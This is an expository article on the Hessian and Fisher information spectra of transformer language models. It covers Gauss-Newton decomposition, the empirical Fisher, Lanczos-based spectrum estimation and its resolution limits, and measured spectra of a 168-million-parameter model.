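# Hessian and Fisher spectra measured in transformers and large language models

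## What are the Hessian and the Fisher matrix of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers in its weight matrices, to lower a loss that measures how badly the predictions match real text. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to the parameters. The Fisher information matrix, or Fisher matrix, describes how much the predicted probabilities change when the parameters change. Both matrices have one row and one column per parameter. Eigenvalues far from zero correspond to directions in which a small step greatly changes the slope of the loss (for the Hessian) or the predicted probabilities (for the Fisher matrix), while eigenvalues near zero correspond to directions in which it changes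 them very little.

This curvature matters for optimization because the largest eigenvalue limits how big a training step can be before the loss diverges. It matters for compression because changing the weights along flat directions, for example by rounding them to fewer bits, barely increases the loss. Statisticians also want to know how many parameters the data determine. The number of steep directions is a rough measure of this, and the local learning coefficient is a more exact one.

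### The loss and the parts of the network

For each position in a text, the network outputs a vector $f$ of scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{f_k} / \sum_j e^{f_j}$. If the next token in the text is $y$, the cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\log p_y$. The training loss $L(\theta)$, a function of all the network's parameters $\theta$, is the average of this loss over all positions. Next-token prediction is therefore a classification problem with a very large number of classes. *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 32,000 classes for Llama 2 and 128,000 for many later models, such as DeepSeek-V3.

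Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention runs several heads in parallel. In each head, a query matrix and a key matrix map the vectors to queries and keys, and the dot product of a query with a key determines how much weight one position gives to another. A value matrix determines what information passes between them, and an output matrix maps the result back to the width of the main vectors. The MLP processes each position separately. An up-projection widens the vector, a nonlinear function acts on it, and a down-projection narrows it again. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vectors into logits.

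For their curvature measurements in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 layers, 16 heads per layer and vectors of 1,024 numbers, for about 168 million parameters in all. The embedding and unembedding matrices account for a tenth of these because the team cut the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, the share would have been 40%, far more than in larger models. Even for a model this small, the Hessian has about $2.8 \times 10^{16}$ entries, which would fill more than 100 petabytes at four bytes each. Instead of storing it, researchers multiply it by chosen vectors and recover eigenvalues from the products with Lanczos methods.

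### Curvature along a direction

Take a unit vector $u$ in parameter space and move a distance $t$ along it. To second order, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta + t u) \approx L(\theta) + t\, u^\top \nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2} t^2\, u^\top H u.$$

If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of the Hessian $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $u^\top H u = \lambda$, so the eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along $u$. The loss curves sharply upward along $u$ if $\lambda$ is large and positive, barely curves if $\lambda$ is near zero, and curves downward if $\lambda$ is negative. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

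Two parameters are enough to see it. Let

$$L(a,b) = (a+b-1)^2 + 0.005\,(a-b)^2,$$

which has its minimum at $a = b = 0.5$. The Hessian has 2.01 in both diagonal entries and 1.99 off the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0.02. A step of length 0.1 that raises both parameters together increases the loss by 0.02. A step of the same length that raises one and lowers the other increases it by 0.0001. Neither parameter is flat taken alone, since both diagonal entries are 2.01; the flat direction exists only as a combination of the two. This is why one needs eigenvalues, and why a list of second derivatives, one per parameter, can miss most of the flatness in a network.

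### Splitting the Hessian in two

The loss depends on the parameters only through the logits. Applying the chain rule twice at a single position gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial \theta_i \partial \theta_j} = \sum_{k,l} \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial \theta_i} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial f_k \partial f_l} \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial \theta_j} + \sum_k \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_k} \frac{\partial^2 f_k}{\partial \theta_i \partial \theta_j}.$$

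Averaged over positions, the first sum is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. The second is the remainder, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs times the second derivatives of the outputs. So $H = G + \text{remainder}$. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) explains that we can get $G$ either by replacing the network with its linear approximation and then taking the Hessian, or by taking the Hessian and dropping the terms with second derivatives of the network.

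For cross-entropy both ingredients are simple. The gradient at the outputs is $p - e_y$, where $e_y$ is the vector with a one at the observed token and zeros elsewhere. The second derivatives at the outputs form the matrix $S = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. With $J$ for the matrix of first derivatives of the logits,

$$G = \text{average of } J^\top S J.$$

For any vector $v$, the number $v^\top S v$ is the variance of the entry $v_k$ when $k$ has probability $p_k$. A variance is never negative, so $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, though the remainder may have some.

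Even a network that only multiplies two weights, $f = ab$, has a remainder. Take the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - y)^2$ at $a = b = 1$. With target $y = 0$, the eigenvalues of $G$ are 2 and 0, and those of $H$ are 3 and −1. With target $y = 1$, the error is zero, so the remainder disappears and both matrices have eigenvalues 2 and 0. The remainder arises because the output is linear in each weight separately but not in both together. Transformers contain many such products (queries with keys, values with output matrices, each layer with the next), so they would have a remainder even without nonlinear functions.

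### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix

The Fisher matrix $F$ is the expected outer product of gradients of the log-probability, with the label drawn from the model's own predictions:

$$F = \text{average over contexts of } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_y \, (\nabla_\theta \log p_y)^\top\right].$$

By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log p_y = J^\top (e_y - p)$, so the expectation becomes $J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[(e_y - p)(e_y - p)^\top]\, J$. The middle factor is the covariance matrix of a single draw from $p$, which is $\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top = S$. Hence $F = G$ at every setting of the parameters, not just at a minimum. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, proved the equality for a much wider family of losses. The equality requires treating the softmax as part of the loss, not the network.

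Because $G$ equals $F$, it also measures how much a small step changes the model's predictions. *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) explains that a small step $\delta$ changes them by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Along a direction with zero Fisher eigenvalue, the predictions do not change to second order. $F$ does not depend on the observed next tokens, so text is needed only to supply the contexts.

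The Hessian $H$ differs from $G$ by a remainder that vanishes when every error at the outputs is zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) analyses a one-head transformer with a task it can solve exactly under squared loss, and there $H$ equals $G$. Natural text allows many continuations, so no model can predict each token with certainty. But the remainder still averages to zero if, in every context, the next token follows the probabilities that the model assigns, because $p - e_y$ then averages to zero. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) states more generally that the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian as the model's distribution approaches the true one.

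Trained models meet neither condition exactly. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) proved a bound on the gap between $H$ and $G$ that shrinks with the errors at the outputs, but the bound does not give the gap's actual size. In the 168-million-parameter model, Meterez and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalues of $H$ and $G$ agreed at all three batch sizes they trained with. The small eigenvalues agreed best at the largest batch size, and $H$ had negative eigenvalues, which $G$ cannot have. The spectrum of $G$ is therefore a fair guide to the large eigenvalues of $H$ but a less certain guide to the small ones.

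### The empirical Fisher is a different matrix

Many papers compute the gradients with the token that actually occurs in the data, where the Fisher matrix calls for one drawn from the model. The result is the empirical Fisher:

$$\tilde{F} = \text{average of } \nabla_\theta \log p_y \, (\nabla_\theta \log p_y)^\top, \quad y \text{ from the data}.$$

Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample estimate of $F$, because its labels come from the wrong distribution. The terminology also varies. Statisticians often say "empirical Fisher" for what machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher, and some machine-learning papers call the empirical Fisher just "the Fisher".

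Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, the only parameter is the difference between their logits, and the model gives token A a probability of 0.99. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian are then both the single number 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The empirical Fisher is 0.0001 when A occurs and 0.98 when the other token does. It averages to 0.0099 if A occurs 99% of the time, matching the other two, but if A always occurs it is 99 times smaller than the Fisher matrix. In a model that has memorised its data, the empirical Fisher goes to zero while the curvature can stay well above it.

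The empirical Fisher and the Fisher matrix also differ in rank, which affects any count of flat directions. An empirical Fisher built from the gradients of $N$ tokens has at most $N$ nonzero eigenvalues, however many parameters the model has. The Fisher matrix has at most $N(V-1)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. If an empirical Fisher computed on a small sample has many zero eigenvalues, most of them may be due to the sample size.

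Substituting the empirical Fisher for the true Fisher remains common. *Complete-SVD* (2026), which uses curvature to compress language models, describes it as a logical choice because the correct label matters most for the loss. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) instead samples labels from the model, arguing that the empirical version mixes the model's errors of fit into what should be a geometric quantity. Shirodkar's choice is better for measuring spectra, and Kunstner and colleagues note that sampling one label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical version.

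### Eigenvalues depend on how the parameters are scaled

The two-weight network $f = ab$ fits a target of 1 perfectly at both $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $a^2 + b^2$ at these points, which is 2 at the first and 100.01 at the second.

Transformers can also be rescaled without changing their predictions. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) shows that this happens when a query matrix is multiplied by $c$ and its key matrix is divided by $c$. The gradient for the queries shrinks by a factor of $c$ and the gradient for the keys grows by $c$, so the queries' own block of the Hessian shrinks by $c^2$ and the keys' block grows by $c^2$. With $c = 10$, the queries look ten thousand times flatter relative to the keys than before, although the model behaves identically. Value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way, and so can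 the up- and down-projections of an MLP that uses ReLU or the gated variant SwiGLU, but not those of an MLP that uses the smoother GELU function. According to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), each head can have its own factor $c$, and the rescaling stays exact with the rotary position encodings common in current models.

Rescaling is only a small part of the freedom to change a model's weights without changing its predictions. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes how any invertible matrix can be inserted between a head's value and output matrices and cancelled by its inverse. For a head of width 64, this gives 4,096 independent directions along which no prediction changes. The Fisher matrix is exactly zero along all of them. The Hessian can be nonzero along them wherever the gradient is nonzero, because these symmetries trace out curves and a straight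 step leaves the curve. The eigenvalue of −1 in the earlier example, at target 0, belongs to such a direction.

The optimizer Adam divides each parameter's update by a running root-mean-square of its gradients, and many studies rescale the Hessian in the same way to obtain the preconditioned Hessian. Its eigenvalues still depend on how the parameters are scaled, but less strongly. Rescaling a block by $c$ changes that block's eigenvalues by a factor of $c$, compared with $c^2$ for the raw Hessian. The remaining dependence can hurt training. When Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a partly trained 124-million-parameter model and resumed training, the loss barely changed at the restart, but perplexity (the exponential of the loss) ended 3.78 points higher than in the run without rescaling.

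Rescaling the parameters cannot change how many Fisher eigenvalues are exactly zero, or how many Hessian eigenvalues are positive, zero or negative. It does change how many lie below a fixed threshold, and numerical measurements have to use a threshold because they cannot identify exact zeros. Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it multiplies every eigenvalue by the number of tokens. Even a "raw" Hessian may depend on a choice of scale. Meterez and colleagues include their per-layer learning-rate multipliers in theirs, so that the contributions of different layers stay comparable as models grow. An eigenvalue of 0.01 may therefore correspond to quite different degrees of flatness in different models.

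## How can a spectrum be estimated when the matrix is too large to store?

The Hessian of the 168-million-parameter model of Meterez and colleagues has more than $10^{16}$ entries, too many to store. Computing all its eigenvalues would also take about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations, since standard methods need on the order of $n^3$ operations for an $n \times n$ matrix. A vector with one number per parameter takes up only 0.67 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Computing a matrix-vector product requires storing only vectors of this size, and researchers infer a whole spectrum from between ten and about a thousand of these products.

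### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Backpropagation gives the gradient $g(\theta)$ of the loss. For a fixed vector $v$, the dot product $g(\theta)^\top v$ is a single number that depends on $\theta$, and its own gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \left( g(\theta)^\top v \right) = Hv,$$

because entry $i$ of the result is $\sum_j v_j\, \partial^2 L / \partial \theta_i \partial \theta_j$. So a program backpropagates once to get the gradient, keeps a record of that calculation, takes the dot product with $v$, and backpropagates again through the whole record.

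The calculation can be done by hand for the earlier two-parameter loss, $L(a,b) = (a+b-1)^2 + 0.005(a-b)^2$. The gradient of $L$ has entries $2(a+b-1) + 0.01(a-b)$ and $2(a+b-1) - 0.01(a-b)$. The dot product of this gradient with $v = (1,-1)$ is $0.02(a-b)$, whose gradient is $(0.02, -0.02)$, or $0.02\,v$. This gives the smaller eigenvalue, 0.02, without writing out the matrix.

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived the same product another way. $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$, so he differentiated every line of the backpropagation algorithm in that direction. The result is exact and needs time and memory proportional to $n$, about as much as one gradient evaluation. Subtracting two nearby gradients gives only an approximation, with rounding errors. Werbos had already derived the algorithm in 1988 by backpropagating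 twice. Podorozhny (2026), in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall*, puts the computation for the double-backpropagation version at about two gradient evaluations, including the first.

A single matrix-vector product takes little computation, but estimating a spectrum requires many. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 products per spectrum, each averaged over 10 million tokens. At two gradients per product, one spectrum takes about eight times the gradient computation of the 3-billion-token training run that produced the model.

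Multiplying a vector $v$ by the Gauss-Newton matrix $G = J^\top S J$ (averaged over positions) takes three steps. The first computes $u = Jv$, the rate at which each logit changes as the parameters move along $v$. The second multiplies by $S$, which turns each entry $u_k$ into $p_k (u_k - \sum_j p_j u_j)$. The third applies $J^\top$ by ordinary backpropagation. *Fast Curvature Matrix-Vector Products for Second-Order Gradient Descent* (Schraudolph, 2002) describes products of this kind, which also take time proportional to $n$. For the preconditioned Hessian, Podorozhny rescales each coordinate once before an ordinary Hessian-vector product and once after it.

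### The Lanczos recurrence

Repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$ stretches it most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Power iteration keeps only the last vector of the sequence $v, Hv, H^2v, \ldots$ and so finds one extreme eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm uses the whole sequence and converges considerably faster. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) gives error bounds for the related task of low-rank matrix approximation. In these bounds, the convergence rate depends on the relative gap between singular values if the method keeps only the last power, and on the square root of that gap if it keeps them all. With a gap of 0.01, keeping all the powers makes the rate ten times faster.

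Lanczos starts from a unit vector $q_1 = v$ and repeats four operations for $j = 1, \ldots, m$:

1. Multiply: $z = Hq_j$.
2. Record the curvature along the current direction: $\alpha_j = q_j^\top z$.
3. Remove what is not new: subtract $\alpha_j q_j$ and, after the first step, $\beta_{j-1} q_{j-1}$ from $z$.
4. Record the length of the rest, $\beta_j = \lVert z \rVert$, and set $q_{j+1} = z / \beta_j$.

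In exact arithmetic, subtracting the components along the two latest directions is enough to make $z$ perpendicular to all earlier ones. For an older direction $q_i$, the symmetry of $H$ gives $q_i^\top H q_j = (Hq_i)^\top q_j$. This is zero because $Hq_i$ is a combination of $q_1, \ldots, q_{i+1}$, all of which are perpendicular to $q_j$. On real computers, rounding errors gradually destroy this perpendicularity, so the algorithm has to restore it.

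The recorded numbers form a small matrix $T_m$, with $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_m$ on the diagonal, $\beta_1, \ldots, \beta_{m-1}$ on the diagonals directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. This matrix describes how $H$ acts within the $m$ explored directions. A laptop can diagonalise $T_m$ even at $m = 1{,}200$. The eigenvalues of $T_m$, written $\vartheta_1, \ldots, \vartheta_m$, are called Ritz values. The weight $\omega_i$ of $\vartheta_i$ is the square of the first entry of the corresponding unit eigenvector of $T_m$, and the weights sum to one.

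To see what these numbers estimate, write the start as a combination of the Hessian's eigenvectors, $v = \sum_i c_i u_i$, and place a mass of $c_i^2$ at each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. The $k$-th moment of this distribution is

$$\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i^k = v^\top H^k v.$$

Lanczos replaces the spectral distribution with one on $m$ points, with mass $\omega_i$ at $\vartheta_i$, that has the same moments up to $k = 2m-1$. The vectors $v, Hv, \ldots, H^{m-1}v$ all lie within the explored directions, so $T_m$ reproduces the dot product of any two of them, with or without one more $H$ in between. The highest power of $H$ in such a product is $(m-1) + 1 + (m-1) = 2m-1$. At depth 1,200, the Ritz values and weights match the distribution's first 2,399 moments, but many different spectra can share those moments.

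### Random starts and the trace

A spectral density gives every eigenvalue the same mass, $1/n$, whereas Lanczos uses masses $c_i^2$ that depend on the start vector $v$. Choosing $v$ at random makes these masses equal on average. Podorozhny proves this for a $v$ whose entries are independently $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$ with equal probability. In that case $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] = I/n$, so $\mathbb{E}[c_i^2] = u_i^\top\, \mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\, u_i = 1/n$ for every eigenvector $u_i$. A Ritz value of weight $\omega$ therefore represents roughly $\omega n$ eigenvalues.

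Stochastic Lanczos quadrature draws one or more random vectors ("probes"), runs $m$ Lanczos steps from each and averages the resulting distributions. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, trace the method and its close relatives back to physics papers of the 1970s. Pearlmutter had referred neural-network researchers to a similar algorithm by Skilling, which uses dot products between the vectors $H^i v$ to estimate the moments of the spectrum.

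Estimating the trace, the sum of all eigenvalues, takes only one product per probe. If the entries of $w$ are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, then

$$w^\top H w = \sum_i H_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j H_{ij},$$

and the second sum averages to zero. For the two-parameter loss above, the probe $(1,1)$ gives 8 and $(1,-1)$ gives 0.04. Their average is 4.02, which is the trace, though neither value alone is anywhere near it.

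Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the relative error of a single-probe trace estimate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an $n \times n$ matrix, provided the moments of the spectrum stay the same as the matrix grows. This condition matters for neural networks, where a few steep directions may carry most of the trace. With Gaussian random probes, the relative error is $\sqrt{2\operatorname{tr}(H^2)} / \operatorname{tr}(H)$. If $k$ equal eigenvalues account for the whole trace, the error is $\sqrt{2/k}$, however many flat directions there are.

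### A worked example with two zero eigenvalues

Let $H$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 10, 1, 0 and 0, and start from $v = (1,1,1,1)/2$. This starting vector gives each of the four eigenvalues a quarter of the mass, so there is no random error. Roh and Yang (2026), in *Accurate Density of States Estimation*, call such a vector ideal, but constructing it is impractical because it requires all the eigenvectors.

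The first product is $Hq_1 = (5, 0.5, 0, 0)$, so $\alpha_1 = 2.75$, the average of the four eigenvalues. Subtracting $2.75\,q_1$ leaves $(3.625, -0.875, -1.375, -1.375)$, which has length $\beta_1 = 4.206$. The second step gives $\alpha_2 = 7.473$, and the small matrix is

$$T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2.75 & 4.206 \\ 4.206 & 7.473 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues, the Ritz values, are about 9.93 with weight 0.26 and 0.29 with weight 0.74. Multiplying the weights by four gives estimated counts of roughly one and three eigenvalues. After two steps, the estimate of the large eigenvalue is nearly right. The other three eigenvalues, 1, 0 and 0, are represented by a single node at 0.29, where $H$ has no eigenvalue.

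No threshold gives the correct number of zero eigenvalues from this output. A cutoff of 0.1 gives an estimate of none and a cutoff of 0.5 gives three, but the true number is two under both. The two nodes and their weights don't contain enough information to recover it. A matrix with eigenvalues of about 10.0004, 0.951, 0.231 and −0.182 has the same first three moments, so an equal-weight start produces exactly the same nodes and weights, yet this matrix has no zero eigenvalues and one negative one. A node near zero therefore represents a group of eigenvalues whose moments it helps to match, and its weight is not a count of zeros.

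A third step separates the group, and Lanczos returns nodes at 10, 1 and 0 with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. It stops there because no new direction remains. The two zeros still share a node, as identical eigenvalues always do. Chen and colleagues describe the same effect in larger matrices, where a tight cluster far from other eigenvalues gets only one node until Lanczos has run enough steps to split it.

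In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated Hessian spectra for a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model during quantization-aware training, which trains a model while rounding its weights to a few bits. They treated estimated eigenvalues between $-10^{-3}$ and $10^{-3}$ as zero. With 3-bit weights, the share of the spectrum in this band rose from 7% at the start to 41% after 80,000 steps. With 1-bit weights, it reached 63%. These percentages are the total weight of the nodes inside the band, so they measure how much of the spectrum is small, and the number of exactly flat directions could be quite different. The eigenvalues also reached a magnitude of about 6 at 3 bits but stayed below 1 at 1 bit, so some of the difference between 41% and 63% may be due to the overall scale.

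Smooth density plots need similar care, because they replace each node with a bell curve of a chosen width. On a $48 \times 48$ matrix, Roh and Yang averaged five runs of ten steps each. With narrow bell curves, the positions of the few nodes produced sharp peaks and valleys in the estimate that were missing or much weaker in the exact spectrum smoothed to the same width.

### How small an eigenvalue can Lanczos resolve?

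As a rule of thumb, according to Meterez and colleagues, a run of depth $m$ resolves eigenvalues with a small relative error down to about

$$\lambda_{\min\,\text{resolved}} \approx \frac{\lambda_1}{m^2},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. At depth 10 the limit is a hundredth of $\lambda_1$, and at depth 1,200 it is about 1.4 million times smaller than $\lambda_1$. Each further factor of ten takes about 3.2 times as many steps. The number of parameters does not appear in the rule.

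After $m$ steps, the Lanczos estimate of the spectrum depends only on moments, which are averages of polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$. Two eigenvalues can be distinguished only if some bounded polynomial of that degree takes clearly different values at them. In the middle of an interval, a bounded polynomial of degree $d$ needs about $1/d$ of the interval's length to change much. Near the ends it needs only about $1/d^2$, so the resolution there improves with the square of the number of steps. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so zero is at the end of its spectrum, where the resolution is finest. Finzi and colleagues give a bound for the trace of $H^{1/2}$ that scales in the same way. For a matrix with only positive eigenvalues, the number of steps it requires grows with the square root of the ratio between the largest and the smallest.

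The Hessian is harder because its negative eigenvalues put zero inside the spectrum. Meterez and colleagues found larger errors for it than for the Gauss-Newton matrix. They attribute this to Lanczos having to resolve the extreme eigenvalues at both ends before it reaches the tail, which effectively halves the depth. Halving a depth of 1,200 would raise the limit from about $\lambda_1/1{,}400{,}000$ to $\lambda_1/360{,}000$. Even that may be optimistic for some Hessians. If eigenvalues filled the range evenly to the same distance on both sides of zero, the polynomial argument would give a limit of only about $\lambda_1/m$.

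Below the limit, Lanczos still accounts for every eigenvalue, but it places them only in large groups. With 1,200 nodes, a matrix with 168 million eigenvalues has an average of 140,000 per node. The groups near zero are even larger, because the largest eigenvalues take up nodes of their own.

### Error bands from the same run

A rule of thumb cannot say how far to trust a particular curve, so Meterez and colleagues also computed bounds. The question they ask for a chosen value $\lambda$ is how many eigenvalues lie above it. They use the Gauss-Radau rule, a variant of the quadrature that forces one node to sit exactly at $\lambda$. This takes no further Hessian-vector products. It adds one row and one column to $T_m$, with the last recorded length $\beta_m$ next to the diagonal and the corner entry

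$$\gamma = \lambda + \beta_m^2\, e_m^\top (T_m - \lambda I)^{-1} e_m,$$

where $e_m$ has a one in its last place and zeros elsewhere. The enlarged matrix has $\lambda$ as one of its eigenvalues. Multiply all the new weights by $n$. The total for nodes above $\lambda$ is then a lower bound on the count, and adding the weight of the node at $\lambda$ itself gives an upper bound.

In the four-eigenvalue example, the bounds after two steps put the number of eigenvalues above 5 between 0.97 and 1.07, so it must be one. The number above 0.5 is between 1.0 and 3.6, and the true number is two. The same run therefore gives an almost exact count near the top of the spectrum and a very loose one near zero, and the gap between the bounds shows how precise each count is.

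Chen and colleagues had earlier derived simpler bounds from the ordinary Ritz weights. For the Hessian of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, these bounds place roughly 94% to 99% of the eigenvalues between −0.1 and 0.1, with 99% probability. A range is more informative than a single percentage because it includes the uncertainty about which side of the threshold a group of eigenvalues falls on.

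The Gauss-Radau band covers only the error from finite depth. It leaves out the error from using the particular probe's masses $c_i^2$ in place of the true density, and the error from using a sample of text. Meterez and colleagues tested these other errors separately. They ran the method on four known spectra, two of them power laws and two shaped like their own estimates for the preconditioned Gauss-Newton matrix and Hessian. The relative error of the estimated eigenvalues stayed small far into the tail. To test the effect of the text sample, they repeated the preconditioned Gauss-Newton measurement with 100 million tokens instead of 10 million and found no significant difference.

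The four test spectra are good tests of whether Lanczos can recover a smooth, slowly falling spectrum. None was designed to contain an abrupt feature below the resolution limit, such as a large block of exact zeros, so they are less informative about spectra that have one.

### Why one probe can be enough but a shallow run cannot

The error from using a random probe averages out over the matrix's many eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues showed that the mass a random unit vector puts on the top $k$ of $n$ eigenvalues follows a beta distribution with mean $k/n$. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, the relative standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/k}$. With one probe, this is 14% for the top hundred eigenvalues and 0.14% for the top million. For the full spectrum of a 168-million-parameter model, their bound gives a less than 1% chance that the estimated share of eigenvalues below a given threshold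 is off by more than 0.02 percentage points. The weights are least reliable for the few largest eigenvalues, but Lanczos finds those individually, so researchers can count the nodes directly.

Consistent with this, Meterez and colleagues found in experiments that one random probe was enough to resolve the spectrum accurately. Finzi and colleagues also saw negligible differences between random vectors when they estimated spectra for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Changing the subset of data had a more noticeable effect.

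Adding more probes cannot make up for running too few steps. Averaging a thousand runs of ten steps gives better estimates of the same 19 moments, but spectra that differ only in higher moments remain indistinguishable. In the worked example, the ideal starting vector already gives the weights that infinitely many probes would give, yet two steps still merge the eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. Chen and colleagues proved that for any method that uses only the first $k$ moments, the average error in placing the eigenvalues is, on some spectra, at least on the order of $1/k$ of the full range.

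Their guarantee for Lanczos has the same form, with an error below $12/(2m-1)$ of the distance between the smallest and largest eigenvalues, or 0.5% at depth $m = 1{,}200$. An error that large would obscure a tail that runs down to a millionth of $\lambda_1$, so claims about the tail have to rest on the Gauss-Radau bands of the particular run. Meterez and colleagues therefore estimated each spectrum from a single random probe and used the rest of their compute to increase depth.

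## What does the whole spectrum of a transformer look like?

The first full Hessian spectra came from image classifiers. According to Meterez and colleagues, Sagun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of small networks exactly in 2016 and 2017, and Papyan and, separately, Ghorbani and colleagues then applied stochastic Lanczos quadrature to larger ones. Trained classifiers had a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers far above it, about as many as there were classes. A language model's classes are the thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, so if the same rule holds, its spectrum should have thousands of outliers.

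In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the full spectra of transformers and convolutional networks to find out why plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains convolutional networks as well as Adam does but trains transformers much worse. The transformers were GPT-2 (125 million parameters), a smaller version of it (11 million), and the image model ViT (86 million). In every network, the spectrum was roughly symmetric around zero at initialization. Most negative eigenvalues disappeared during training, leaving a bulk and some outliers. The shapes were so similar that Zhang and colleagues stopped looking for an explanation in the full spectrum and examined individual parameter blocks instead.

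The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the Hessian's negative eigenvalues must all come from the remainder. A symmetric spectrum suggests that the remainder dominates at initialization. The remainder shrinks as training reduces the output errors.

These plots show the overall shape of the spectrum but little detail in the bulk. Zhang and colleagues drew smooth densities and divided each spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue, which removes the absolute scale. On such a plot, an eigenvalue a thousand times smaller than the outliers looks the same as one a million times smaller. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) has the same limitation in its analysis of the full Hessian of a small GPT, trained on the toy task of shifting each character of Shakespeare's text by one place in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue was about 217 and most of the others were "near zero". Seeing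 any structure among the small eigenvalues requires plotting eigenvalue against rank on logarithmic axes and running Lanczos for enough steps to resolve them.

### A 168-million-parameter model, resolved to rank ten million

Meterez and colleagues trained their 168-million-parameter model with Adam on 3 billion tokens of web text, using batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences and tuning the learning rate for each. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens, so training took about 2.9 million updates at batch size 1 but only about 2,900 at batch size 1,024. After 10%, 50% and 100% of training, they estimated the full spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix, each with and without Adam's rescaling, using 1,200 Lanczos steps per estimate. Granziol and Juarev had already measured much larger language models, but with only 10 to 20 steps, which resolves the tail poorly.

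At batch sizes 1 and 64, the spectrum splits into a head and a tail near rank 8,192, the size of the vocabulary. The eigenvectors in the head lie mostly in the unembedding matrix. This matches the result for vision models, with tokens as the classes. Meterez and colleagues connect it to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's last-layer vectors to cluster by class late in training.

A simplified case shows where the number comes from. Suppose the vector $h$ that enters the unembedding matrix were the same at every position. The Gauss-Newton block for that matrix would then be the Kronecker product

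$$S \otimes hh^\top,$$

in which each entry of $S = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ multiplies a full copy of $hh^\top$. The matrix $hh^\top$ has one nonzero eigenvalue and $S$ has $V - 1$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. So out of the 8.4 million parameters in the unembedding matrix, only 8,191 directions would be curved, about one per token. Real vectors differ between positions, which adds many smaller eigenvalues below these.

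The head disappears at batch size 1,024. Meterez and colleagues attribute this to Adam. When batches are small, noise dominates the gradients, and their mean square in each coordinate is roughly proportional to the curvature in that coordinate. Adam divides by the square root of this mean square, which turns a curvature of $c$ into something like $\sqrt{c}$ and so compresses the head without removing it. When batches are very large, Adam can cancel the curvature of the unembedding matrix completely, because the matrix's steep directions line up with individual coordinates.

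Beyond the head, the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their rank $i$,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is called the capacity exponent. The fits give about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.65 for the Hessian. The other rows of the table follow from these two numbers.

| | Gauss-Newton matrix | Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity exponent $\alpha$ | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Fall in the eigenvalue when the rank grows tenfold | 9.1 times | 4.5 times |
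| Fall from rank $10^5$ to rank $10^7$ | 83 times | 20 times |
| Sum of the eigenvalues over a tenfold range of ranks, compared with the range before | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |

The last row shows that the curvature outside the few steepest directions is not negligible. Each direction between ranks $10^6$ and $10^7$ is flatter than any between $10^5$ and $10^6$, but there are ten times as many of them, so their total curvature is slightly larger for the Gauss-Newton matrix and more than twice as large for the Hessian.

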